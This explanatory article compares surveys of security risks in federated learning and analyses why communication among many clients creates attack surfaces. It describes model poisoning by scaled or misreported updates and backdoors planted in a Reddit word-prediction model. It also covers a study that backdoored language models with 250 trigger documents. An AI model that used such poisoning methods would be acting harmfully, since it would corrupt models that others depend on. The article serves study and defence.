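# Security Risks in Federated Learning: What the Surveys Find, and Why Communication Among Many Participants Creates Them

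## What is federated learning, and what do its participants send each other?

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners hold, without first gathering the data in one place. The owners can be people with phones, or organisations such as hospitals and banks. Each owner's computer trains a copy of the model on the local data and sends the resulting changes in the model to a coordinating computer, which combines them and sends out the improved model. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading the text or the pictures.

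A participant that holds data is called a client, and the coordinator is called the server. The change that a client sends is an update, and one cycle is a round. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. An update is also a list of numbers, normally one for each weight. In the 2016 experiments, an update for a small image-recognition network contained 1,663,370 numbers. Clients do not send their photographs or messages, but their updates contain a good deal of information computed from them.

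### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a book-length survey of the field, provides the usual template for a round of training. The server first selects some of the clients that qualify to take part. Only a fraction of phones qualify at any moment, because a phone typically has to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training neither slows it nor drains its battery. The server then sends the selected devices the current model and a program for training it.

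Each selected client then trains the model locally, usually by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of local examples and computes the gradient, which indicates how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's error on that batch. It adjusts the weights slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch. When it finishes, it uploads its update to the server. The server waits until enough clients have reported, drops any that are late, averages the updates it has received and applies the average to the shared model. In Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android, a round succeeds only if a preset minimum number of clients report, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023).

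*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model for Gboard that Google trained over 3,000 rounds in 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. About 35.5 million devices were available at some point during training, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The rounds had 19.5 million places in total, so each contributing device took part a little over twice on average.

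The phones do not use the model to make suggestions during training. Engineers test the finished model and release it separately, which gives them a chance to catch a bad one.

### How FedAvg combines the updates

The standard rule for the averaging step is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. For the clients that take part in a round, it reads:

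$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $t$ counts the rounds, and $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$. $S_t$ is the set of clients whose results the server uses in that round, and $k$ is any one of them. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total across $S_t$. Client $k$ trains $w_t$ on its own data to produce $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The new shared model $w_{t+1}$ is the average of these local models, weighted by the number of training examples each client holds.

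Clients can instead send only the difference between their trained model and the one they received, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$. The server then computes $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_k$, the form used in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The result is the same as when clients send their full models, because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one.

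Suppose the model has a single weight, which currently stands at 2.0, and three clients take part:

| Client | Examples ($n_k$) | Share ($n_k/n$) | Weight after local training | Update ($\Delta_k$) | Share × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 2.2 | +0.2 | +0.12 |

The last column adds up to 0.11, so the new weight is 2.11. An average that ignored the amounts of data would have given about 2.17, because client A's large update would have counted as much as client C's. The server has no access to the data, so it has to rely on the $n_k$ that each client reports.

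FedAvg was designed to reduce communication. Phones have slow uplinks but reasonably fast processors, so it makes sense for each phone to do a lot of training between uploads. A client that goes through its $n_k$ examples $E$ times in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ training steps per round. With 600 examples, five passes and batches of ten, it takes 300 steps before each upload. McMahan and colleagues tried these settings on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds. A simpler method, in which each client took one step per round, needed 626 rounds.

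Averaging the weights of separately trained networks does not always work. When the same team averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the resulting network performed badly. When both had started from the same weights, the averaged network did better on the full training set than either network alone. The server therefore has to broadcast a common model at the start of every round.

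FedAvg and its variants are still the usual aggregation algorithms. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, call FedAvg the most widely used, and all fourteen software platforms that Chen and colleagues compared support it.

### Types of federation

Gboard is a cross-device federation, in which the clients are a very large number of small devices. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations. Avent and colleagues say a cross-silo federation typically has 2 to 100 clients, while a cross-device one can have up to ten billion. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds of organisations in a cross-silo federation. A hospital can take part in every round, and the server knows which hospital it is, whereas a phone takes part only once or a few times and the server has no fixed address for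 it. In addition, 5% or more of the phones in a round can be expected to drop out. Daly and colleagues cite two real cross-silo systems, one that trains on the medical records of several hospitals and one that trains a fraud detector on the financial data of several banks.

The data can also be split among clients in two ways. Suppose it forms a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. In horizontal federated learning, the clients have the same columns but different rows. Gboard phones, for example, all hold typed text, but each phone's text comes from a different user. In vertical federated learning, the clients have different columns for the same people, as when a bank and a retailer in one city share many customers.

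Participants in a vertical federation exchange embeddings and gradients rather than whole-model updates. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the example of an insurer that wants to predict risk with the help of a health centre and a maker of wearable devices. The three first use a cryptographic protocol to find the customers they have in common while keeping the identifiers private. For each shared customer, the health centre and the device maker run their own data through their own part of the model and send the insurer an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the data. The insurer joins the embeddings, makes a prediction and compares it with the known outcome. It then sends each partner the gradient for that partner's embedding, which the partner uses to adjust its part of the model. After training, the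 partners still have to send embeddings whenever the model makes a prediction.

*Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that few vertical systems are in real use. Most vertical methods assume that the participants' records match completely, but this was true of only 0.2% of the potentially linked database pairs in the paper's sample from a large public collection. Public databases only loosely resemble companies' customer records, so the exact figure may not apply to companies, but matching records is a real difficulty. Vertical learning has still been run on commercial data, in an experiment at Alibaba. *FedUD* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) combined records from an advertising platform and a media platform, covering 563.5 million displayed adverts, and matched users by a scrambled device identifier.

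In all of these examples, one party coordinates the training. The peer-to-peer version has no server. Each client trains a model, exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages what it receives with its own. At any moment the clients hold slightly different models, which should gradually converge. Somebody still has to decide what model to train and how. In 2019, Avent and colleagues listed putting peer-to-peer learning into practice as an open problem. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reviews production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, all of which use a server. Direct connections are harder to set up between phones than between organisations.

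In Google's newest system, phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates to a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area on the server whose contents the operator cannot read, and the training rounds run there. This would not be federated learning by the definition Avent and colleagues gave in 2019, under which raw data never leaves the client. The 2024 review proposed a broader definition that requires only that clients keep control over their data and over the programs that may process it. Research on attacks mostly assumes the older arrangement, in which clients keep the data and send updates.

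### Data that differ from client to client

In federated learning, a client's data rarely look like a random sample from one common pool. This violates the assumption, made in much of statistics, that data are independent and identically distributed (IID). People form the same letters with different strokes, some emoji are popular with only one group of users, and photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia. Some clients also have far more data than others. Data that differ across clients in these ways are called non-IID.

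To test an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. The number of rounds needed for 99% accuracy rose from 20 to 229. Extra local training could also increase the number of rounds. When clients made five passes over their data, treating all of it as a single batch each time, FedAvg needed 1,000 rounds on this split, compared with 483 for the simpler one-step method.

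Non-IID data do not always slow training. The same team built a text-prediction task from Shakespeare's plays, with one client for each speaking role. At the best setting, the model reached its target accuracy in 41 rounds on the roles as written and in 192 when the team shuffled the lines evenly among the clients. The team guessed that a few roles have a lot of text, which makes local training on them especially useful. The two-digit split is therefore best read as a stress test. In general, though, honest clients can send very different updates, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack.

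### Security, privacy and the possible attackers

An attack on a federated learning system can damage its integrity, availability or confidentiality. The system has integrity if nobody can improperly influence the training or the resulting model. It is available if training can run and deliver a usable model when the participants need one. It is confidential if nobody learns more about the participants' data than the system is meant to reveal. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) makes a similar distinction for trusted hardware, where an outsider should not be able to influence a computation (integrity) or gain any information about it (confidentiality).

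In ordinary computing, "security" often covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. From here on, a security risk is a threat to integrity or availability, and a privacy risk is a threat to confidentiality. Integrity and availability are harder to separate. Chen and colleagues class attacks that ruin the model's accuracy as threats to availability, and attacks that plant hidden behaviour in the model as threats to integrity. A ruined model could also be called a failure of integrity, but it counts as a security risk either way.

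Attackers differ in which part of the system they can access and in whether they are willing to break the protocol. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn from the data it receives. Daly and colleagues' 2024 review describes such an attacker at the server as someone who cannot deploy new code there but can store and analyse all the data the server receives. A malicious attacker is also willing to break the protocol.

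| Attacker | Honest-but-curious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Studies the models it receives in the rounds it joins | Also manipulates its training data or its update |
| Server | Studies the updates it receives | Also alters the model it sends out or the way it combines updates |
| Outsider on the network | Records the traffic it can read | Also alters, blocks or injects messages |
| Colluding group | Pools what its members have seen | Also coordinates what its members send |

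A colluding group can include the server, and its members need not act in the same round. One person can get much the same effect without partners by posing as many clients, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Avent and colleagues add two groups that never take part in training, the engineers who receive its results and anyone who can use or inspect the released model.

A single malicious client's influence depends heavily on the type of federation. If all clients are weighted equally, one phone among Gboard's 6,500 contributes about 0.015% of the average in the few rounds it joins, while one hospital in a federation of ten contributes 10% and can do so in every round.

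## Why does communication among many participants create attack surfaces?

A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can read, alter, inject or block something. Communication adds such points, but it does not by itself make a system easy to attack. When a company trains a large model in its own data centre, the processors exchange gradients far more often than the phones in a federation send updates, but the company owns all of those processors and chose their data. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that the central security issue is where the trust boundaries lie and what information crosses them. In federated learning, the clients and the server usually belong to different owners, so almost every message in a round crosses a trust boundary.

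### The messages in one round

| Message | Who can read it | Who can falsify it | What the receiver cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client offers to take part | The server | The client | Whether this is a separate, genuine participant with the data and computing power it claims |
| The server sends the model and the training program | Every selected client | The server | Whether other clients received the same model, and whether it is the true result of the last round |
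| A client sends its update and its number of examples | The server | The client | Whether honest training on real data produced them |

Encrypting the connections keeps outsiders from reading or changing these messages, and *Vulnerabilities in Federated Learning* (Bouacida and Mohapatra, 2021) describes secured channels as common practice. But encryption protects a message only in transit, so it doesn't stop a dishonest sender or an overly curious receiver.

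*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) notes that to be selected, a client may exaggerate its resources when it offers to take part. The server then sends out the model, and the client trains it unobserved. At this stage, according to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a malicious client controls settings including the measure of error that training tries to reduce, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. The server supplies a training program, but in a basic system it has no proof that the client ran it.

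Clients must also trust the server, because it decides which version of the model each client receives. A client that sees only its own copy cannot tell whether the server has sent it a different version from the others.

Four properties of this exchange explain most of the attacks on it: the server has no access to the clients' data or training, averaging gives each client direct influence on the model, every client receives the model, and the exchange repeats over multiple rounds.

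### The server cannot see the data or the training

A federated server does not hold the participants' training data, so it cannot search that data for errors and fakes, remove them and train again, as a company can with data it has collected. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, attributes the new attack surfaces of federated learning to this limited visibility. The limitation is hard to remove because keeping data out of the server's sight is the reason for using federated learning.

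Poisoning means corrupting a model through manipulated data or manipulated updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) points out that the defences available at the time required inspecting either the training data or the individual models that clients submit. The server does not have the training data. If it uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets it see only the sum of the updates, it cannot inspect the individual models either.

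A server without secure aggregation can at least look for unusual updates. But many filtering rules assume that honest updates resemble each other, and Dang and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail when the data are strongly non-IID.

### Averaging gives every client a direct influence on the model

In centralised training, a data contributor influences the model only through training that someone else runs. A federated client instead sends numbers that go directly into the average, and it can make them up without doing any training. A plain average doesn't limit the influence of any one value, so a single large enough number can move it any distance.

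The three-client example from the previous section shows two ways to exploit this. Client A holds 100 of the 1,000 examples, and its honest update of +0.5 adds 0.05 to the model's single weight. If it sends +5.0, it adds 0.5, and the new weight is 2.56 instead of 2.11. A can also send its honest update but claim to hold 8,100 examples. Its share of the average then rises from 10% to 90%, and the new weight is about 2.46. A server can cap both the update and the claimed number of examples, but tight caps also limit honest clients that have unusual data or a lot of it.

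Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how much this direct influence helps an attacker. They trained a word-prediction model on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, treating each user as a client, and tried to make it complete certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. Attackers who could manipulate their updates needed 8 clients to succeed half the time on average. Attackers who could manipulate only their training data needed 400, or 50 times as many, according to the paper's introduction, and about 2,000 (2.5% of all clients) according to its results section.

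### Every client receives the model

Each client needs a copy of the model to train it, so an attacker who controls a client can search the model for inputs it gets wrong and test a malicious update privately before sending it. Li and colleagues call an attacker's knowledge "grey-box" when the attacker knows the model at a particular stage, possibly an old one, and they regard this as the most general setting for attacks on federated learning. How many versions of the model an attacker sees depends on the federation. An attacker who controls a phone that takes part twice in a month sees two versions, while one who controls a hospital's client that joins every round sees them all.

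A series of snapshots also contains information about the other clients. The difference between one version and the next is the round's combined update, and a client can subtract its own part. In the three-client example, client C sees the weight go from 2.00 to 2.11. If C knows that its own share of the change was 0.12, it can work out that A and B together contributed −0.01, but not how much each contributed. With only two clients, the subtraction would leave exactly the other client's weighted update, from which an attacker may be able to recover some of the training data. In a round with 6,500 phones, it would leave the sum of 6,499 updates.

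### Repeated rounds allow repeated attempts

Bouacida and Mohapatra observe that in conventional training, a malicious data provider usually has to supply the poisoned data before training begins. In federated learning, a malicious client can change its approach from round to round, depending on how the model has responded.

For example, an attacker who wants to cancel the effect of averaging has to enlarge the update by the right factor, which depends on settings the attacker may not know. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe how the attacker can instead increase the factor each round and check whether the change appears in the next version of the model. This method needs all the openings described so far: a server that cannot check the training, averaging that includes enlarged updates, and a fresh copy of the model to test.

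Repetition also helps the defenders, because later updates from honest clients can overwrite the damage. In the same team's experiments, a single malicious update could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The backdoor worked almost every time at first but gradually weakened. Some backdoors lasted much longer than others. An attacker can also try again if the operator keeps training the model after release.

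### How the number of clients matters

Suppose an attacker controls a fraction $p$ of a large population, and the server picks $K$ clients at random for each round. The chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

When 1% of clients are malicious and all clients have equal weight, this gives:

| Clients per round ($K$) | Chance of at least one malicious client | One client's share of the average | Malicious clients' expected combined share |
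|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 6,500 | Nearly 100% | 0.015% | 1% |

Larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker, but they also dilute each attacker's influence. The two effects cancel out on average, which is why the last column never changes. With 10 clients per round, a malicious client takes part only occasionally but has a large effect on the model when it does. With 6,500, about 65 malicious clients take part in a typical round and together have a small, steady effect. These results assume that malicious clients send updates of ordinary size. In a round of 100 clients, an attacker who multiplies an update by 100 undoes the dilution, unless the server limits the size of updates.

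The work needed to compromise a given percentage of participants also depends on the size of the federation. One per cent of the 8.5 million phones that trained Gboard's Japanese model is 85,000 phones, whereas breaking into one hospital in a federation of ten compromises 10% of the participants.

Chen and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that much of the research exaggerates the danger. Many experiments place a fixed number of attackers in every round, whereas a real server usually picks clients at random. If it picks 10 clients out of 100, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of having at least four malicious clients in a round must compromise 71 of the 100. A given client has only a 0.001% chance of being picked in five particular rounds in a row.

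Random selection prevents attackers from choosing which rounds they join, and it hinders attacks that need several accomplices in the same round or participation in many consecutive rounds. But it does little to keep a patient attacker out of a long training run. Over 100 rounds, the same client can expect to take part ten times, and the chance that the server never picks it is about 0.003%.

### What changes without a server

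A federation with one server and 100 clients needs 100 links, one for each client. If there is no server and every client connects to every other, the number rises to $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$. The system has to secure each link, and each client has to establish the identity of 99 others. Most peer-to-peer designs use far fewer links. For example, 100 clients in a grid where each has four neighbours need 200.

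Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Federated Learning*, describe a choice between using a central server, which is a single point of failure, and removing it, which leaves many connections to manage. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, agree that removing the server eliminates the threats it poses, but warn of new threats to privacy.

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) traces those threats to clients receiving their neighbours' updates individually. When there is a server, only the server can read individual updates, and an ordinary client sees just the average of everyone's. In the peer-to-peer setting, a client that only observed could reconstruct its neighbours' training data, and one that broke the protocol could take control of their models. Peer-to-peer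 learning was worse, or at best equal, even when compared with a federation in which every client joined every round, the least private arrangement with a server. The protections the paper considers require every client to connect to every other, which brings back the 4,950 links.

Corruption, however, tends to spread more slowly without a server. Pasquini and colleagues consider five clients in a chain, each averaging its model with those of its immediate neighbours. By the time an update from one end reaches the other, it has shrunk to 1/54 of its original strength. With a server, every client would have received it at 1/5 of its strength.

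An attacker's position therefore matters. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, note that if a server fails to filter out a poisoned update, the update reaches the whole federation in one round, whichever client sent it. But when they planted a backdoor in one client of a ring network, it survived for only some steps around the ring. *DBA-DFL* (2025) found that a backdoor attack split among several clients was much less successful when those clients were unevenly spread across the network. These limits give little protection against an attacker who can choose which clients to compromise. Gabrielli and Tolomei developed a method for finding the most damaging positions from a map of the network, and it worked on all six types of network they tried.

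### How centralised training compares

Centralised training is also vulnerable to poisoning, because its data often come from strangers too. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for about $60.

Even a much smaller share can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.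 The experiments were centralised, so 250 documents doesn't correspond to a particular number of malicious clients, but they show that a model can be compromised even when a tiny percentage of its training data is bad.

Accepting contributions from strangers is an old problem, but in federated learning the strangers also do the training. They can send updates that no real data would produce, and they can watch the model develop and adjust their updates in response. Nobody can examine the data behind their contributions. Their updates also leave their devices round after round, so whoever runs the server or breaks into it has repeated chances to study them. Centralised training has no stream of updates from data owners, but the organisation that runs it holds everyone's raw data, and a single break-in could expose all of it.

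## Which security risks do the surveys identify, and where do their lists differ?

The main surveys of attacks on federated learning all cover poisoning and attempts to learn about participants' data from the updates or the model. Their lists otherwise vary a lot. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on those two threats, while Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list ten types of security attack and treat privacy separately. The lists differ mostly because the teams chose to count different things, and only occasionally because they disagreed about the evidence.

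### How the surveys chose their papers

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues documented their search in the most detail. They followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for reporting how a review found and selected its sources. They report running 59 queries on six databases, but they name only five. After removing duplicates, they screened 2,002 papers by keywords, title, abstract and "impact score", and kept the 217 that scored above 5. In the journal version, they give the total as 203.

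A threshold like this probably favours established venues and older papers. The queries also named specific attacks, such as "federated learning backdoor attacks", so they were better suited to finding work on known attacks than on new ones. The team's count of papers per attack type, in which poisoning dominates 2023 and 2024, therefore measures what researchers study, not how often anyone attacks a real system.

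P V and colleagues ran a similar search for papers from 2017 to 2026. They looked for papers from influential venues with "significant citations", detailed algorithms and comparisons with earlier methods. Their survey is the most up-to-date of the broad surveys, but its preference for highly cited papers makes it less likely to include the newest attacks.

The other surveys relied more on their authors' judgement:

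- Lyu and colleagues covered roughly five years of research and focused on attacks by insiders, meaning the clients and the server.
- Mothukuri, Parizi and colleagues, in *A survey on security and privacy of federated learning*, published in 2021, wrote a broad overview for people deciding whether to adopt the technology.
- Bouacida and Mohapatra organised their survey around five questions, including what makes attacks unique to federated learning. They mostly set privacy aside.
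- Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving security and privacy in federated learning systems*, reviewed a narrower set of attacks but ran their own experiments to compare the defences.
- Li and colleagues picked the threats and defences they considered most representative.
- Xie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on vulnerability of federated learning*, looked only at weaknesses in the learning process and left out system and network security.

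The comparison below leaves out *Securing federated learning* (Krishna and Anusha, 2026) because it is weak evidence about which risks matter. The review used a formal search procedure to narrow about 400 records to 15 studies, but most of the 15 use federated learning to detect intrusions into other systems, such as networks of household devices, and contain little about attacks on federated learning itself. The published search terms also exclude papers from 2026, yet four of the 15 are from that year.

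### How they sort the threats

Lyu and colleagues sort attacks by who carries them out, whether they happen during or after training, and whether they harm privacy or robustness (the model's ability to withstand manipulation). Li and colleagues cover six stages of a federated system, from selecting clients to giving users access, and distinguish harm to the model's usefulness from harm to privacy. P V and colleagues make almost the same distinction, between threats that impair performance and threats that steal information.

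Bouacida and Mohapatra start from weaknesses instead of attacks. Their eight sources of vulnerability include accidents and the difficulty of getting many organisations to agree on rules. Xie and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker tampers with and what suffers as a result. For example, falsifying training labels is a "data-to-model" attack, and recovering data from an update is a "model-to-data" attack.

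The table groups the surveys' categories by the kind of harm. A dash means the survey has no main category for that harm.

| Survey | Corrupting the model | Disrupting training or not contributing | Fooling the finished model | Learning about participants' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Untargeted poisoning (Byzantine); targeted poisoning (backdoor) | – | Evasion | Inference of typical examples, membership, properties, or training inputs and labels |
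| Mothukuri and colleagues (leading threats only) | Poisoning; backdoors | Communication bottlenecks | – | Inference |
| Bouacida and Mohapatra | Compromised clients; compromised server; weak aggregation; collusion | Communication; accidental failure | Malicious users of the released model | Gradient leakage |
| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues | Byzantine attacks; model poisoning | – | – | Membership, attribute and reconstruction attacks |
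| Li and colleagues | Poisoning; Sybil attacks | Promise breaking; communication attacks | Evasion | Inference; inversion; eavesdropping |
| Xie and colleagues | Data-to-model; model-to-model; composite | Free-riding (within model-to-model) | – | Model-to-data |
| Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Data poisoning; model poisoning; GAN-based; Sybil; backdoor | Free-riding; jamming; straggling; dropout | Evasion | A separate list of privacy attacks |
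| P V and colleagues | Poisoning; backdoors | Free-riders; channel attacks; denial of service | Evasion | Inference; reconstruction; inversion; model extraction; eavesdropping |

Gaps in the surveys' lists often reflect assumptions about who could attack. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues assume that all connections are encrypted, so they don't consider most outsiders. In their discussion of security, they also assume that the server won't sabotage the model, because a rational operator has no reason to damage its own product. That is sensible for an operator acting in its own interest, but it doesn't cover someone who has broken into the server. If a survey omits a threat, that is therefore poor evidence that the threat is minor.

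### Ten attack types and five dimensions

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues give the most detailed list, with ten types of risk. Four are already familiar: data poisoning, model poisoning (through manipulated updates), Sybil attacks and backdoors. A GAN-based attack uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other to produce realistic fake data. Free riders collect the shared model without doing their part of the training. Jamming blocks wireless signals, and evasion alters an input so that the finished model misjudges it. The last two types are clients that respond late (stragglers) and clients that stop responding (dropouts).

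The team describes each type by whether the attacker is an insider, which phase the attack affects, whether it has a specific target, what the attacker intends, and whether the attack takes one attempt or continuous participation.

| Attack type | Attacker | Phase affected | Specific target? | Intent | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Insider or outsider | Training | Sometimes | Malicious | Continuous |
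| Model poisoning | Insider | Training | Sometimes | Malicious | Continuous |
| GAN-based | Outsider | Training | Sometimes | Malicious | Continuous |
| Sybil | Insider or outsider | Training or use | Sometimes | Malicious | Continuous |
| Backdoor | Insider | Training | Yes | Malicious | Continuous |
| Free-riding | Insider | Training | No | Exploitative | Continuous |
| Jamming | Outsider | Training or use | No | Disruptive | One attempt |
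| Evasion | Outsider | Use | Sometimes | Disruptive | One attempt |
| Straggling | Insider | Training or use | No | Disruptive | Continuous |
| Dropout | Insider | Training or use | No | Disruptive | Continuous |

The team acknowledges that these entries describe typical cases. Some are questionable. The team classes GAN-based attackers as outsiders in the table, but in the text it describes an attacker who poses as an ordinary client and adds that any internal client could do the same. It also classes backdoors as continuous, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted one with a single update.

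The ten types also overlap, so they aren't ten independent risks. They include goals (a backdoor), methods (data poisoning), ways to gain influence (a Sybil attack) and tools (a GAN). One attacker could use a GAN to make fake training data and give it to several fake clients to plant a backdoor, and that attack would fit four rows of the table. The team cites an experiment by Fung and colleagues in which two fake clients made a model misread 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s. The team lists it under Sybil attacks, but it was also targeted poisoning.

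### Bottlenecks, slow clients and dropouts

Mothukuri and colleagues list communication bottlenecks among the leading security threats, alongside poisoning and backdoors. This grouping is odd, because a connection can be slow without an attacker. Under the definition Li and colleagues use, a threat is some kind of misbehaviour, so an ordinary slow connection would not qualify.

Bottlenecks arguably belong on the list of security risks because they can damage the model. Bouacida and Mohapatra explain that slow or unreliable connections cause more clients to drop out, and that losing clients this way can bias the result. If rural clinics have the worst connections, for example, the model may learn too little from their patients. An attacker can also create bottlenecks deliberately. P V and colleagues discuss them under "channel attacks", where an adversary adds delays, reduces bandwidth or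 causes interference.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues include the related problems of straggling and dropout in their list but mark them in grey, because researchers don't traditionally treat them as intentional attacks. They add that an attacker could withdraw clients at a critical moment, or target clients with unusual data to skew the model.

Limited bandwidth is an engineering constraint that becomes a security risk when someone can cause or worsen a shortage to stop or distort training. The server may not be able to distinguish an attack from an ordinary shortage, since some phones drop out of every round anyway. The two need different remedies, because smaller updates help with a slow network but won't stop an attacker from withdrawing clients on purpose.

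### Backdoors and the meaning of "Byzantine"

Lyu and colleagues define a backdoor attack as targeted poisoning. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues agree in their text but give backdoors a separate row in their table. Mothukuri and colleagues list backdoors separately from poisoning, as do P V and colleagues. Xie and colleagues put them in a "composite" category for attacks that tamper with both data and updates.

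Separating method from result resolves most of this disagreement. Poisoning is how the attacker corrupts the model, and a backdoor planted during training is one possible result, whichever heading it appears under. The composite category is too narrow, because an attacker doesn't have to tamper with both the data and the model. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, attackers who could manipulate only their data also succeeded, though they needed many more clients. The boundary between categories is also unstable. P V and colleagues class attacks on rare, unusual inputs ("edge-case" attacks) as backdoors, while Xie and colleagues class them as data-to-model attacks.

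The distinction still matters when judging a claim that a defence "stops poisoning", because the defence may stop only one kind. Lyu and colleagues warned in 2020 that researchers had built most defences to stop attackers from ruining the model, and had never tested them against backdoors. A model with a backdoor works normally on most inputs, so a method that prevents a collapse in accuracy may miss the backdoor.

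"Byzantine" causes similar confusion. The word comes from a computing problem about how to reach agreement when some participants are faulty or dishonest. Lyu and colleagues use it for untargeted attacks that aim to ruin the model or prevent training from converging. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also associate Byzantine attacks with preventing convergence, but they note that the defective updates can come from software bugs, transmission errors or honest clients with unusual data. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues use the word as an umbrella term for poisoning, Sybil attacks and backdoors. A method described as "Byzantine-robust" could therefore protect against different things in different papers. From here on, "Byzantine attack" means poisoning that aims to degrade the model or stop it from converging.

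### Where inference attacks belong

An inference attack threatens confidentiality because it uses the model or the updates to learn something about the training data, such as whether a particular patient's record was included. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues include confidentiality when they define security attacks, but put privacy attacks in a separate part of their classification. P V and colleagues treat information theft as one of two kinds of threat to robustness. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues separate security from privacy, as do Lyu and colleagues, who call the security side "robustness".

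Separating security attacks from privacy attacks makes it clear who is harmed. A poisoned model harms the people who rely on it, while an inference attack can harm a participant even if the model works perfectly. But some attacks involve both. Bouacida and Mohapatra focus on security but include gradient leakage, because an attacker who learns about honest clients can make malicious updates look like theirs. Similarly, an attacker using GAN-based poisoning can first imitate other participants' data, which breaches their privacy, and then use the imitations to corrupt the model.

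Whether a survey lists inference attacks under security or privacy changes its count of each, but not the danger the attacks pose. This affects comparisons such as the finding by Mothukuri and colleagues that security threats outnumber privacy threats.

### Does only one survey in sixteen cover both?

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues claim that only 1 of 16 surveys attempts to cover both privacy and security, but their comparison table contradicts this. The table has 16 rows, one for their survey and 15 for earlier ones, and marks each topic as included, partially included or not included.

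| Coverage of attacks and defences | Number of surveys |
|---|---|
| Both security and privacy fully included | 6 |
| Both at least partially included, but not both fully | 5 |
| Only security or only privacy included | 5 |

Eleven of the 16 surveys cover both subjects at least partially. Six of these are marked as covering both fully: the team's own survey and those by Hu, Hallaji, Rodríguez-Barroso, Blanco-Justicia, Mothukuri and their colleagues. The text beside the table also describes the surveys by Hu and Hallaji as addressing attacks and defences in both subjects.

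The table better supports a narrower version of the claim. Two other columns record whether each survey offers a taxonomy, or structured classification, of security and of privacy. Only the 2025 team's survey and one of the 15 earlier ones, by Mothukuri and colleagues, get full marks in both. The team may have meant this narrower claim.

The table also omits relevant surveys. It has no row for the survey by Lyu and colleagues, which covers both subjects, as its title indicates. It also leaves out the survey by Li and colleagues, which the 2025 team cites elsewhere as a source on evasion attacks.

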